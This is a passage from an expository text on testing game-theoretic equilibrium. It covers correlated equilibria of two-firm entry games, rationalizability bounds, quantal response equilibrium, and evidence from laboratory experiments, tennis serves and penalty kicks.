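- firm 1 stays out when told to if 0.6 · q01 ≥ 0.4 · q00;
- firm 2 enters when told to if 0.7 · q01 ≥ 0.3 · q11;
- firm 2 stays out when told to if 0.3 · q10 ≥ 0.7 · q00.

Suppose a mediator draws (0,0) with probability 0.1, (1,0) with probability 0.5 and (0,1) with probability 0.4. A firm that hears "enter" is certain to be alone, so it obeys. If firm 1 hears "stay out", the chance that firm 2 has been told to enter is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so firm 1 expects 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 from entering. If firm 2 hears "stay out", it expects 0.7 − 0.5/0.6 = −0.13 from entering. Both therefore stay out when told to, and the draw is a correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash mixture, because neither firm enters in a tenth of the markets and both firms enter in none.

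The mediator's advice has to be private for this to work. If both firms heard all of it, neither would follow advice to stay out of an empty market, and they would be left choosing among the Nash equilibria. Private signals can therefore achieve more than a public signal, which can produce only averages of Nash equilibria.

Correlated equilibrium still rules out much of what rationalizability allows. If both firms always stay out, neither firm's condition for staying out holds, since 0.6 × 0 is less than 0.4 × 1. Always playing (0,0) is rationalizable only because each firm may be sure that the other will enter, and rationalizability allows both to be wrong in every market. Aumann showed in 1987 that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior probabilities and update them with what each has learned. Firms that are always wrong about each other cannot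 share such a prior.

Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, give a short recipe for finding all the correlated equilibria of a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria and a mixed one. The set has five corners. Three are the Nash equilibria. To find the other two, take the mixed equilibrium's probabilities, replace one of the two outcomes that are not pure equilibria with zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. In the entry example this gives:

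| Corner | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.420 | 0.120 | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| Never both | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Never neither | 0.512 | 0.146 | 0.341 | 0 |

The five corners form two pyramids that share a base, the Nash triangle. On one side of the triangle, both firms enter too rarely for a Nash mixture, and on the other side they enter too often. The double pyramid fills about 13 per cent of the tetrahedron in this example. In Brandenburg and colleagues' traffic game, where a driver gains 1 by crossing alone and loses 99 in a collision, it fills about 0.5 per cent, because even a small chance of a collision makes a driver stop at a green light.

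Hints can make the two firms' choices match less often than in the mixed equilibrium, but not more often. The total frequency of (1,1) and (0,0) is 0.46 in the mixed equilibrium and at most 0.341 at the other corners of the double pyramid, so it is at most 0.46 anywhere in it. If the two firms in the example both entered or both stayed out in more than 46 per cent of a very large number of markets, neither Nash nor correlated equilibrium could explain it.

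For a fugitive and a pursuer, hints add nothing. With t = (0.4, −0.7), α1 = −1 and α2 = +1, the conditions for player 1, the fugitive, are the same as before, and those for player 2 are reversed. Together they require

q10 ≥ 1.5 · q11 ≥ 3.5 · q01 ≥ 2.33 · q00 ≥ q10,

where 2.33 stands for 7/3. The chain begins and ends with q10, so every inequality must be an equality. Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, this leaves only the mixed equilibrium, with 0.42, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.18. The intuition is that any hint that helped the pursuer would hurt the fugitive, who would then do better by ignoring the advice.

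Peeters and Potters prove that the correlated equilibria coincide with the Nash equilibria when the only Nash equilibrium is completely mixed or a player has a strictly dominant strategy. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, divides games without dominant strategies into competitive games, which have a single correlated equilibrium, and coordination or anticoordination games, where the set of correlated equilibria has five corners. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games*, confirm by computer enumeration that, apart from ties, the set of correlated equilibria in a two-by-two game is always a single point or a double pyramid. If data from two competitors or two partners reject the Nash mixtures, the players may therefore be receiving private hints, but private hints cannot explain a rejection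 for a fugitive and a pursuer.

### The same outcomes but not the same probabilities

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer state that in the two-by-two game with known payoffs, two rounds of rationality give the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium and therefore the same restrictions on the data. The claim about outcomes is correct if Nash equilibrium includes mixed equilibria. Outside the multiplicity region, both theories allow the same single outcome. Inside it, pure equilibria allow only two outcomes when the players are competitors, but the mixed equilibrium gives all four outcomes positive probability.

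The second part does not follow, because the two theories limit the probabilities differently. To apply two rounds of rationality, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer assign a weight to each of the four outcomes at each pair of payoffs in the middle square. These weights need only be non-negative and add up to one. Nash equilibrium would also require the weights on (1,1) and (0,0) to be in the ratio given above, and the weights on (1,0) and (0,1) to be large enough to go with them. Their statement earlier in the article that a researcher can learn similar things about the payoffs under the two theories is more accurate.

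The difference remains when payoffs vary across markets. Suppose again that t1 and t2 are independent standard normal variables and that α1 = α2 = −1. Staying out is dominant for both firms in 25.0 per cent of markets, so neither enters. Rationalizability also allows both firms to stay out throughout the multiplicity region, which raises the total to as much as 36.7 per cent. Nash equilibrium allows at most 28.4 per cent, which is reached when the firms play the mixed equilibrium at every payoff in the region. Because the ratio of (1,1) to (0,0) changes with the payoffs, the pooled data no longer need to have one particular ratio.

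Molinari and Rosen reach the same conclusion about outcomes using the relabelling from the last section, which treats staying out as firm 2's higher action. The relabelled entry game is *supermodular*, meaning that a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other.

In a supermodular game, the highest actions that survive repeated deletion form a pure Nash equilibrium, and so do the lowest (Milgrom and Roberts). In the multiplicity region, the highest pair is firm 1 in and firm 2 out, the lowest is the reverse, and these are the only two pure equilibria.

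This result can be powerful in games with many actions. Molinari and Rosen apply it to two firms that set prices for competing products. That game has only one equilibrium, so the highest and lowest surviving prices are the same, and rationalizability gives the equilibrium prices. In the entry game the result excludes nothing, because (1,0) and (0,1) are the ends of the order and the other two outcomes lie between them. As Molinari and Rosen note, (0,0) and (1,1) are not pure equilibria but can result from the mixed one, so firms could produce any outcome under either theory. The theorem concerns which outcomes can occur, not how often, so it cannot show that the two theories restrict frequencies in the same way. It also does not apply to the game between a fugitive and a pursuer, because every game it covers has a pure equilibrium and that game has none.

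### Ambiguity aversion, maxmin play and collusion

Rationalizability and equilibrium both assume that players maximize expected payoff given some belief. But a player may be unwilling to assign probabilities to the opponent's actions, or the two players may be cooperating. Three precise versions of these possibilities can serve as alternatives to equilibrium.

Under *strategic ambiguity aversion*, which Kashaev and Salcedo take from a 2019 paper by Mass, firms play the rationalizable outcome where there is only one and never enter where there are several. At t = (0.4, 0.7), each firm might lose money by entering and is sure to earn zero by staying out, so the outcome is always (0,0). This behaviour is always rationalizable, since staying out is a firm's best response if it expects its rival to enter. It is never an equilibrium in the multiplicity region, because each firm would gain by entering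 alone. A researcher who does not know the α's can still find it hard to tell this behaviour apart from pure equilibrium, as a later section explains.

Under *maxmin play*, each firm chooses the action whose worst payoff is higher, even if it could work out what its rival will do. In the multiplicity region, this also gives (0,0), but it differs from ambiguity aversion in the edge cells. Let t1 = 0.4 and t2 = −0.3. Firm 2 would lose money even as a monopolist, so it stays out, and firm 1 could enter safely. An ambiguity-averse firm 1 enters, since (1,0) is the only rationalizable outcome. A maxmin firm 1 stays out because it would lose 0.6 if firm 2 entered. Maxmin players never choose a strictly dominated action, so their behaviour is level-1 rational, but this example shows that it need not be level-2 rational.

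Under *collusion*, the firms choose the outcome with the largest total profit and share it through payments that the researcher does not see. At t = (0.4, 0.7), the total is 0.4 if firm 1 enters alone, 0.7 if firm 2 enters alone, −0.9 if both enter and zero if neither does, so firm 2 enters alone. In the multiplicity region, colluding firms always choose entry by the firm that would earn more alone, which is one of the pure equilibria. Collusion therefore differs from equilibrium play elsewhere, in markets that could support both firms. At t = (1.5, 1.2), entering is dominant for each firm, but if both enter they earn a total of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Firm 1 would earn 1.5 alone, so under collusion it enters and pays firm 2 to stay out. With α1 = α2 = −1, colluding firms both enter only if t1 and t2 are both above 2, whereas independent firms both enter once t1 and t2 are above 1.

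The table below shows how often each outcome would occur under each theory if t1 and t2 were independent standard normal variables and α1 = α2 = −1. A range gives the lowest and highest frequencies the theory allows for that column on its own.

| | Neither enters | Both enter | One firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.725 |
| Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed | 0.250 to 0.284 | 0.025 to 0.050 | 0.666 to 0.725 |
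| Correlated equilibrium | 0.250 to 0.289 | 0.025 to 0.055 | 0.666 to 0.725 |
| Rationalizability | 0.250 to 0.367 | 0.025 to 0.142 | 0.608 to 0.725 |
| Strategic ambiguity aversion | 0.367 | 0.025 | 0.608 |
| Maxmin play | 0.708 | 0.025 | 0.267 |
| Collusion | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.749 |

Maxmin play is easy to distinguish from the other theories, because it keeps firms out of many markets where a rival poses no threat. The gap between Nash and correlated equilibrium is far smaller than sampling error in most datasets. With 1,000 markets, the standard error of a frequency near 0.28 is about 0.014, while the upper limits of the two theories differ by 0.005. Collusion and pure equilibrium differ mainly in how often both firms enter, which is rare under either theory when the average monopoly profit is zero. A researcher would learn more about collusion from larger markets.

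Setting the payoff from staying out (action 0) to zero is harmless for players who maximize expected payoff, as the first section showed, but it matters for maxmin players, who compare payoffs across different choices by the opponent, and for colluding players, who add their payoffs together. In the coordination game from the first section, both players get 2 if both choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 0, and nothing if they differ. The worst payoff from either action is zero, so a maxmin player has no reason to prefer one. In the reduced table, action 0 always pays zero and action 1 may pay −1, so the same player would seem to prefer action 0. The reduced table causes a similar error for collusion in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual silence has the largest total in the original payoffs, with 3 for each suspect, but the smallest in the reduced table. A researcher can use the reduced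 table to test these two theories only if action 0 actually pays nothing, as it does for a firm that stays out of a market.

Different firms, or the same firms in different markets, may also follow different theories. Aradillas-Lopez (2025), in *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior*, assumes that in each market the players either play a pure equilibrium or cooperate to maximize their total payoff, and estimates how often they do each. The method uses the number of entrants, which both theories predict uniquely. Applied to the entry decisions of the American home-improvement chains Lowe's and Home Depot, it finds both kinds of behaviour, with cooperation less likely in larger markets. The result assumes that the chains follow no other theory, and that an observed variable accounts for any connection between how they behave in a market and the observed features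 that affect their profits there.

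## Testing equilibrium when the payoffs are known

When a researcher knows t and α, the cell that a game falls in determines which assumption about the players the data can contradict. Three games with α1 = α2 = −1, where the thresholds are 0 and 1, illustrate the possibilities:

| Payoffs (t1, t2) | Cell | Outcomes left by deletion | What other outcomes would contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.2 | Corner | (1,1) | The rationality of any firm that stays out |
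| 1.5, 0.4 | Edge | (1,0) | Firm 1's rationality if firm 1 stays out; firm 2's belief in firm 1's rationality if both enter |
| 0.4, 0.7 | Multiplicity region | All four | Nothing, but the frequencies can contradict equilibrium |

In the edge cell, (1,1) shows that firm 2 was not certain that firm 1 would enter, because otherwise entering would not be firm 2's best reply. Results in corner and edge cells can test only the conditions that Nash equilibrium and rationalizability share.

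### One hundred plays in the multiplicity region

Suppose 100 separate pairs of players each play the game once at t = (0.4, 0.7). Neither firm enters in 30 plays, firm 1 enters alone in 40, firm 2 enters alone in 25, and both enter in 5.

If every pair plays an equilibrium, the probabilities lie in the Nash triangle, where (1,1) and (0,0) occur in the ratio 0.28 to 0.18. The two players chose the same action in 35 plays. Equilibrium therefore predicts about 35 × 0.28/0.46 = 21.3 plays at (1,1) and 13.7 at (0,0), while the actual numbers are 5 and 30. The chi-square statistic divides each squared gap by the predicted count and adds up the results:

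(5 − 21.3)²/21.3 + (30 − 13.7)²/13.7 = 12.5 + 19.4 = 31.9.

The statistic has one degree of freedom because the two counts must add up to 35. If equilibrium were true, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5 per cent of samples and 31.9 in about two samples in a hundred million, so the test rejects Nash equilibrium.

The other 65 plays do not add to the evidence. If 76 per cent of pairs play the mixed equilibrium, 8 per cent play (1,0) and 16 per cent play (0,1), the expected counts are exactly 40 at (1,0) and 25 at (0,1), so the whole misfit comes from the matching plays.

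Private hints do not fully explain the result either. In a correlated equilibrium, a firm whose hint is to stay out cannot gain on average by entering. Firm 2 stayed out in 70 plays, and firm 1 entered in 40 of those. If firm 2 had entered in all 70, it would have gained 0.7 in 30 plays and lost 0.3 in 40, for a net gain of 9. That gain is a little over two standard errors above zero, so it is evidence against correlated equilibrium, but much weaker than the evidence against Nash equilibrium.

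The data do not reject rationalizability, but no data from this game could reject it. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) measures a theory's precision as the share of possible outcomes it rules out, a measure Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. Rationalizability has a precision of 3/4 in a corner or edge cell and zero in the multiplicity region.

### What the rejection assumes

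The test treats the payments as the players' utilities. If both players instead count losses double, entering against a rival feels like a loss of 1.2 to firm 1 and 0.6 to firm 2, and the predicted ratio of (1,1) to (0,0) falls from 0.28/0.18 to 0.28/0.72. Equilibrium then predicts 9.8 plays at (1,1) and 25.2 at (0,0), and the statistic is 3.3, too small to reject at the 5 per cent level. A rejection could therefore mean that equilibrium fails, that the assumed utilities are wrong, or both.

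When the payments are certain, this problem affects only tests in the multiplicity region. An experimenter can reduce it by paying players in chances to win one fixed prize. A player who maximizes expected utility values an extra 10 per cent chance of the prize the same whatever chance they already have, so risk aversion no longer affects their choices.

The test also assumes that the plays are independent. If one pair played 100 times, each result might depend on the previous one. If the correlation between successive plays were 0.5 and fell geometrically with the number of plays between them, the variance of the frequencies would be about three times as large, and the corrected statistic would be about 10.6. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance would be nine times as large and the statistic about 3.5, so the test would no longer reject equilibrium. Players who meet repeatedly can also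 reward and punish each other, which creates equilibria that the single game does not have.

Small departures from equilibrium are hard to detect. If (1,1) made up half of the matching plays instead of the predicted 61 per cent, a researcher would need about 160 matching plays to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting equilibrium. That would take about 460 plays in total if players matched as often as in the example. If every pair played a pure equilibrium, there would be no matching plays, so the test could not be run.

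### Laboratory tests of dominance

In a 1994 experiment by Randolph Beard and Richard Beil, one player could take a sure $9.75 or let a second player decide. The second player then chose between an outcome that paid the first player $10 and the second $5, and one that paid the first $3 and the second $4.75. A selfish second player would choose the first outcome, so a first player who expected this would let them decide. About two thirds of first players took the sure $9.75.

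Most first players took the sure $9.75, but a small doubt about the second player's rationality was enough to justify that choice. Letting the second player decide is worth 3 + 7p dollars on average, where p is the probability that the second player makes the selfish choice, and this is more than $9.75 only if p is above 0.96. Far fewer first players took the sure amount when it was $7, which is the better choice only if p is below 0.57.

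The same calculation shows which edge cells are informative. When entry is dominant for firm 1 and α2 = −1, firm 2 should stay out if it thinks firm 1 will enter with probability above t2. At t2 = 0.95, a 6 per cent doubt that firm 1 will enter could lead firm 2 to enter. At t2 = 0.4, entering would require a doubt of more than 60 per cent, so entry there reveals much more about firm 2's beliefs.

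In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) compared each subject's choices across two versions of a game, so she did not have to interpret single choices. Each subject played every position in a ring of players, where each player's payoff depends on the next player's action. The two versions differ only in which action is dominant for the last player. A rational subject who believes the last player is rational will change their action in the next-to-last position, while one who does not think about the last player's payoffs has no reason to change.

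An experimenter could use the same idea in the entry game by keeping t2 at 0.4 and setting t1 to 1.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other. Firm 2 stays out in the first game and enters in the second if it expects its rival to be rational, but makes the same choice in both if it ignores its rival's payoffs.

Kneeland found that 93 per cent of subjects were rational and 71 per cent also believed that others were rational, which suggests that about a fifth of people are rational but do not rely on others being rational. The share fell to 44 per cent with one more level of belief and to 22 per cent with another, but those levels do not matter in a two-by-two game.

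The design assumes that people who do not reason about a player's payoffs also do not respond to them. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can distort the measured depth of reasoning. They propose a new class of ring games and compare how the same individuals are classified in these games and in standard ones. Experimenters can separate doubts about the opponent from limited reasoning by having subjects play against a computer they know to be rational, which also removes any concern for the opponent's earnings.

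### Games with only a mixed equilibrium

Mixed equilibrium is easiest to test in a game between a fugitive and a pursuer, because the only equilibrium of that game is mixed. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran 12 such games with 864 students at the University of Bonn. Each student played one game 200 times, always in the same role, against opponents drawn at random from a group of four. After each round they saw their opponent's choice.

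In their game 1, player 1 gains 1 point by switching from "down" to "up" if player 2 plays "left" and loses 10 if player 2 plays "right". If "up" and "left" are action 1, then t1 = −10, α1 = 11, t2 = 1 and α2 = −11. The equilibrium probabilities are therefore 1/11 for "up" and 10/11 for "left". The table compares the equilibrium and observed frequencies in four of the games.

| | "Up", equilibrium | "Up", observed | "Left", equilibrium | "Left", observed |
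|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.909 | 0.690 |
| Game 3 | 0.273 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.793 |
| Game 6 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.636 | 0.596 |
| Game 7 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.909 | 0.564 |

In game 1, player 2 chose "left" much less often than equilibrium predicts, but lost very little money by doing so. Since player 1 chose "up" 7.9 per cent of the time, "left" paid only 0.13 points more than "right" on average. Choosing "right" 31 per cent of the time for 200 rounds cost about 8 points, or 13 euro cents, while students earned about 24 euros in total. Players who are close to indifferent have little reason to learn the equilibrium frequencies.

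Game 6 is less informative because its equilibrium probabilities are near one half. Every reasonable theory predicts even odds in a symmetric game, and Selten and Chmura deliberately included few games of this kind.

They compared Nash equilibrium with four rival theories. In two of them, players react to a small sample, which consists of the opponent's past actions in one theory and the payoffs from the player's own actions in the other. In *impulse balance equilibrium*, the payoffs a player misses by choosing one action balance those missed by choosing the other, with losses counted double. The fourth is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more payoff. Nash equilibrium fitted worst and impulse balance best.

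Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found errors in these calculations. With the errors corrected, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four theories did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but still found that the two sampling theories did better than quantal response equilibrium. They conceded that the tests do not distinguish strongly among the four theories.

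The exchange also shows that loss aversion, which saved equilibrium from rejection in the 100-play example, does not always do so. Brunner and colleagues found that the other non-Nash theories, with loss aversion added, fitted data from earlier experiments better than impulse balance did. But in the Bonn games, adding loss aversion made Nash equilibrium fit worse. A researcher therefore has to measure loss aversion and cannot assume that double-weighted losses explain a rejection.

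Selten and Chmura made game 7 from game 1 by adding constants to some payoffs without changing either player's gains from switching. The two games therefore have the same t and α, and the same reduced table. Yet player 2 chose "left" 69 per cent of the time in game 1 and 56 per cent in game 7, a difference of more than three standard errors. This was the largest gap among six such pairs, so it overstates the typical one. It still suggests that players sometimes respond to features of the payoffs that the reduced table leaves out, perhaps because game 7, unlike game 1, gives them something to gain by cooperating.

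### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Students may play mixed equilibria badly because they lack practice and the stakes are low. Professional athletes have a lot of practice and play for high stakes. A tennis server chooses whether to serve to the left or the right, and the receiver guesses which. The researcher doesn't know the probability of winning for each combination, but can see who wins each point, and this is enough to test equilibrium.

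Suppose a serve to the left wins 58 per cent of points when the receiver expects it and 79 per cent otherwise, while a serve to the right wins 49 per cent when expected and 73 per cent otherwise. If the receiver expects "left" two thirds of the time, both directions win 65 per cent. If the receiver expects "left" half the time, a serve to the left wins 68.5 per cent and one to the right 61 per cent, so the server could gain by serving left more often. Unequal win rates therefore indicate that the receiver is not playing the equilibrium mixture.

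In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches and found equal win rates. Critics objected that the sample was too small to reveal a moderate departure from equilibrium. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) answered this objection with 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches.

They grouped the serves by match, server, side of the court, and whether the serve was a first or second one, so that the payoffs within each group were the same. They gave each group a score between 0 and 1, based on how likely its split of won points between the two serve directions would be if both directions had the same chance of winning. If play is in equilibrium in every group, these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scoring involves a random draw, so they repeated the test 10,000 times on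 the same data.

The test rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level in only one of the 10,000 repetitions for men's first serves, but in 45 per cent of them for women's. Equilibrium fitted women's matches well when the receiver ranked in the top half of players and badly when she did not. The departures were still small. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, women won 57.9 per cent of points when they served left and 56.6 per cent when they served right. By contrast, the same method rejected equilibrium every time on data from Barry O'Neill's 1987 laboratory experiment, in which 25 pairs of students each played a card game 105 times.

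Gauriot and colleagues also found that the test in the 2001 study rejects equilibrium too often when it is true if there are many matches with few points each. That study had few matches with many points each, so its result was sound.

If payoffs don't depend on earlier serves, equilibrium also requires that a server's choices not depend on them. Gauriot and colleagues found that both men's and women's serves depended on earlier ones, and women's more so. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, argue that this need not contradict equilibrium. If a server is more accurate when repeating the previous direction, or a receiver returns a repeated serve better, the payoffs depend on the previous serve, and so do the equilibrium probabilities.

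They modelled the whole service game, the run of points that one player serves, and added serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option. With these changes, they rejected equal win probabilities for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They estimated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing the best direction at every point.

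The size of that gain depends partly on the scoring system, since a server who wins each point with probability 0.50 wins half of his service games, while one who wins each point with probability 0.55 wins 62.3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that Djokovic would not adjust, although Anderson and colleagues expect a receiver to learn a predictable pattern eventually. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gain too, but they repeated the calculation with randomly drawn values of the estimates and still found a significant improvement. They attribute servers' failure to serve optimally to mistaken beliefs about their chances of winning, since servers respond almost optimally to the beliefs that best explain their choices.

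The two tennis studies are compatible. Gauriot and colleagues showed that left and right serves win almost equally often within a match. Anderson and colleagues showed that win rates can differ in particular situations within a service game, and these differences can cancel out over a match.

In football, the main difficulty is that few players take enough penalties against the same goalkeeper. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied all 459 penalty kicks from three years of elite French and Italian football. Gauriot and colleagues recount that the three looked for predictions that hold even when the data combine many different kickers and goalkeepers, such as that kickers should choose the center more often than goalkeepers do. The data were consistent with these predictions. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, a test at the 10 per cent level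 rejected equal scoring rates for five, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance. In a 2003 study of 1,417 kicks, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found unequal scoring rates at the 5 per cent level for only two of 22 kickers, but he treated all the goalkeepers a kicker faced as the same.

Combining data from different opponents can make equilibrium play look like a mistake. Suppose a server plays the equilibrium against two receivers and serves equally often to each. Against the weaker receiver, serves in either direction win 70 per cent of points, and the server serves left 80 per cent of the time. Against the stronger receiver, serves in either direction win 50 per cent, and the server serves left 20 per cent of the time. In the combined data, serves to the left win 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent of points and serves to the right win 54 per cent. A researcher who did not separate the receivers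 would wrongly conclude that the server should serve left more often.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a theory in which players can make mistakes but have correct beliefs. In the entry game, firm 1 enters if t1 + p2 · α1 plus a random error is positive, where p2 is firm 2's true probability of entry, and firm 2 behaves in the same way. The error may represent a miscalculation or a part of the firm's payoff that the researcher cannot observe.

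The usual version is the logit form, in which a firm whose expected gain from entering is g enters with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λg)). When λ is zero, each firm enters with probability 1/2, and as λ grows, the firms' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. At t = (0.4, 0.7) and α1 = α2 = −1, with λ = 2, firm 1 enters with probability 0.37 and firm 2 with probability 0.66. The firm with the higher monopoly profit therefore enters more often, whereas in the mixed Nash equilibrium it enters less often. If a subsidy raises t1 to 0.6, firm 1's probability of entry rises to 0.50, but in the mixed Nash equilibrium it would stay at 0.7.

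Experimenters often found that quantal response equilibrium fitted their data very well. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit is little evidence for the theory unless the researcher restricts the distribution of payoff errors in advance. If the errors only have to average zero, then for any game and any frequencies of each player's actions, some error distribution will reproduce those frequencies.

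Payoff errors that average zero can make the theory fit the 100-play data. Firm 1 entered in 45 plays and firm 2 in 30, so firm 2's average gain from entering was 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. It should have entered every time, but it stayed out in 70 plays. Suppose firm 2's error is +0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7. Entering then seems to be worth 0.95 with the positive error and −0.05 with the negative one, so the theory predicts that firm 2 enters exactly 30 per cent of the time. Firm 1's average gain was 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10, and an error of +0.55 with probability 0.45 and −0.45 with probability 0.55 likewise yields its observed entry rate of 45 per cent.

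The theory assumes that the two players' errors are independent, so the errors cannot explain every pattern in the data. If every pair played this same quantal response equilibrium, both firms would enter in 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5 per cent of plays, compared with 5 per cent in the data. Haile and colleagues' result is about each player's own frequencies, which experimenters usually report.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by listing properties the responses should have. Each action has some chance of being chosen, small changes in payoffs cause small changes in behaviour, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and a better action is more likely than a worse one. The last requirement rules out the errors invented for firm 2, which made it choose the better action less than half the time.

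These requirements restrict behaviour considerably. In one of Goeree and colleagues' games, the row player wins 9 if both players choose their first action, and all other payoffs are 1 or −1. In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the first action half the time and the column player one sixth of the time. Under the four requirements, the row player's probability must be between 1/2 and 1 and the column player's between 1/6 and 1/2, which leaves only 16.7 per cent of the possible pairs. The theory also predicts that the row player will choose the first action more often when its prize is raised, while Nash equilibrium predicts no change. In experiments, people do choose the first action more often when the prize is raised.

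Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, note that models with random errors and models based directly on the four requirements allow the same behaviour when each player has two actions. They prove that the behaviour allowed can differ when a player has three or more actions.

Haile and colleagues recommend testing the theory across several related games while holding the distribution of errors fixed or limiting how it can change. A researcher who estimates λ separately for each game gives up most of this test. Selten and colleagues point out that estimates of λ in the 2011 exchange ranged from 0 to 3.62 across sets of two-by-two games, so a value estimated from one experiment may not fit the next.

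Games 1 and 7 from Bonn provide such a test. The logit form predicts the same frequencies in both games because it depends only on the gains from switching, but the players behaved differently. In game 7, player 1 chose "up" 14.1 per cent of the time, so "right" gave player 2 an average of 0.55 points more than "left". Player 2 still chose "left" 56 per cent of the time. At these averages, player 2 chose the worse action more often, so quantal response equilibrium fails even under only the four requirements.

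## Testing equilibrium when the payoffs are estimated

Researchers who study real markets do not observe the payoffs, so they cannot tell which cell of the payoff plane a market falls in. They usually assume a distribution of payoffs across markets, calculate how often each outcome should occur under each theory, and compare these predictions with the observed frequencies.

### From cells to frequencies

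Let P11 be the share of markets that both firms enter, P10 the share that only firm 1 enters, P01 the share that only firm 2 enters, and P00 the share that neither enters. If play is rationalizable, both firms enter whenever deletion leaves only (1,1), so P11 is at least the probability that this happens. The same reasoning gives lower bounds on the other three shares. If t1 and t2 are independent standard normal variables and α1 = α2 = −1, then P11 ≥ 0.025, P00 ≥ 0.250, P10 ≥ 0.304 and P01 ≥ 0.304.

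If the markets do not differ in ways the researcher can observe, rationalizability implies only these four inequalities. The lower limits add up to 0.883, and the other 0.117 is the probability of the multiplicity region, where any outcome can occur in any proportion. If the data satisfy all four inequalities, subtracting each lower limit from the observed frequency of its outcome leaves four non-negative numbers that add up to 0.117. A selection rule that assigns outcomes in the multiplicity region in those proportions reproduces the data.

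Pure Nash equilibrium predicts exactly P11 = 0.025 and P00 = 0.250. Mixed equilibria can raise both frequencies, up to the limits listed in an earlier section, which come from integrating the mixed-strategy probabilities over the multiplicity region. When both α's are −1, each firm's mixing probability equals the other firm's monopoly profit, so both enter with probability t1 · t2. The integral of t times the normal density from 0 to 1 is 0.157, so mixing can add at most 0.157² = 0.025 to P11. The probability that neither enters is (1 − t1)(1 − t2), so mixing can add at most (0.341 − 0.157)² = 0.034 to P00.

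| | Both enter | Neither enters | Firm 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 rationality | 0.025 to 0.250 | 0.250 to 0.708 | 0.079 to 0.421 |
| Rationalizability | 0.025 to 0.142 | 0.250 to 0.367 | 0.304 to 0.421 |
| Nash, pure or mixed | 0.025 to 0.050 | 0.250 to 0.284 | 0.304 to 0.421 |
| Pure Nash | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.304 to 0.421 |

The first row comes from a set of inequalities that Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer propose for firms that never choose a dominated action but may not expect the same of their rivals:

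- Pr(t1 ≥ −α1, t2 ≥ −α2) ≤ P11 ≤ Pr(t1 ≥ 0, t2 ≥ 0)
- Pr(t1 ≤ 0, t2 ≤ 0) ≤ P00 ≤ Pr(t1 ≤ −α1, t2 ≤ −α2)
- Pr(t1 ≥ −α1, t2 ≤ 0) ≤ P10 ≤ Pr(t1 ≥ 0, t2 ≤ −α2)
- Pr(t1 ≤ 0, t2 ≥ −α2) ≤ P01 ≤ Pr(t1 ≤ −α1, t2 ≥ 0)

The published article has a misprint in the second line, where the last term reads α2 instead of −α2. With α1 = α2 = −1, the printed upper limit would be 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.134, which is below the lower limit of 0.250, so no data could satisfy both limits.

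Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer point out that these inequalities leave out some implications of level-1 rationality. Suppose that neither firm enters in 70 per cent of markets, both enter in 3 per cent, only firm 1 enters in 8 per cent and only firm 2 in 19 per cent. Each frequency lies within its limits. But firm 1 enters in only 11 per cent of markets, although entry is dominant for it in 15.9 per cent, so it must sometimes have chosen a dominated action.

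### The same data with a different competition effect

Suppose that both firms enter in 10 per cent of a very large number of markets, neither enters in 25 per cent, and each enters alone in 32.5 per cent. At α1 = α2 = −1, rationalizability can explain these data if both firms enter in 64 per cent of the markets in the multiplicity region, each wrongly expecting to be alone. Nash equilibrium cannot explain them, because at these values it allows both firms to enter in at most 5 per cent of all markets.

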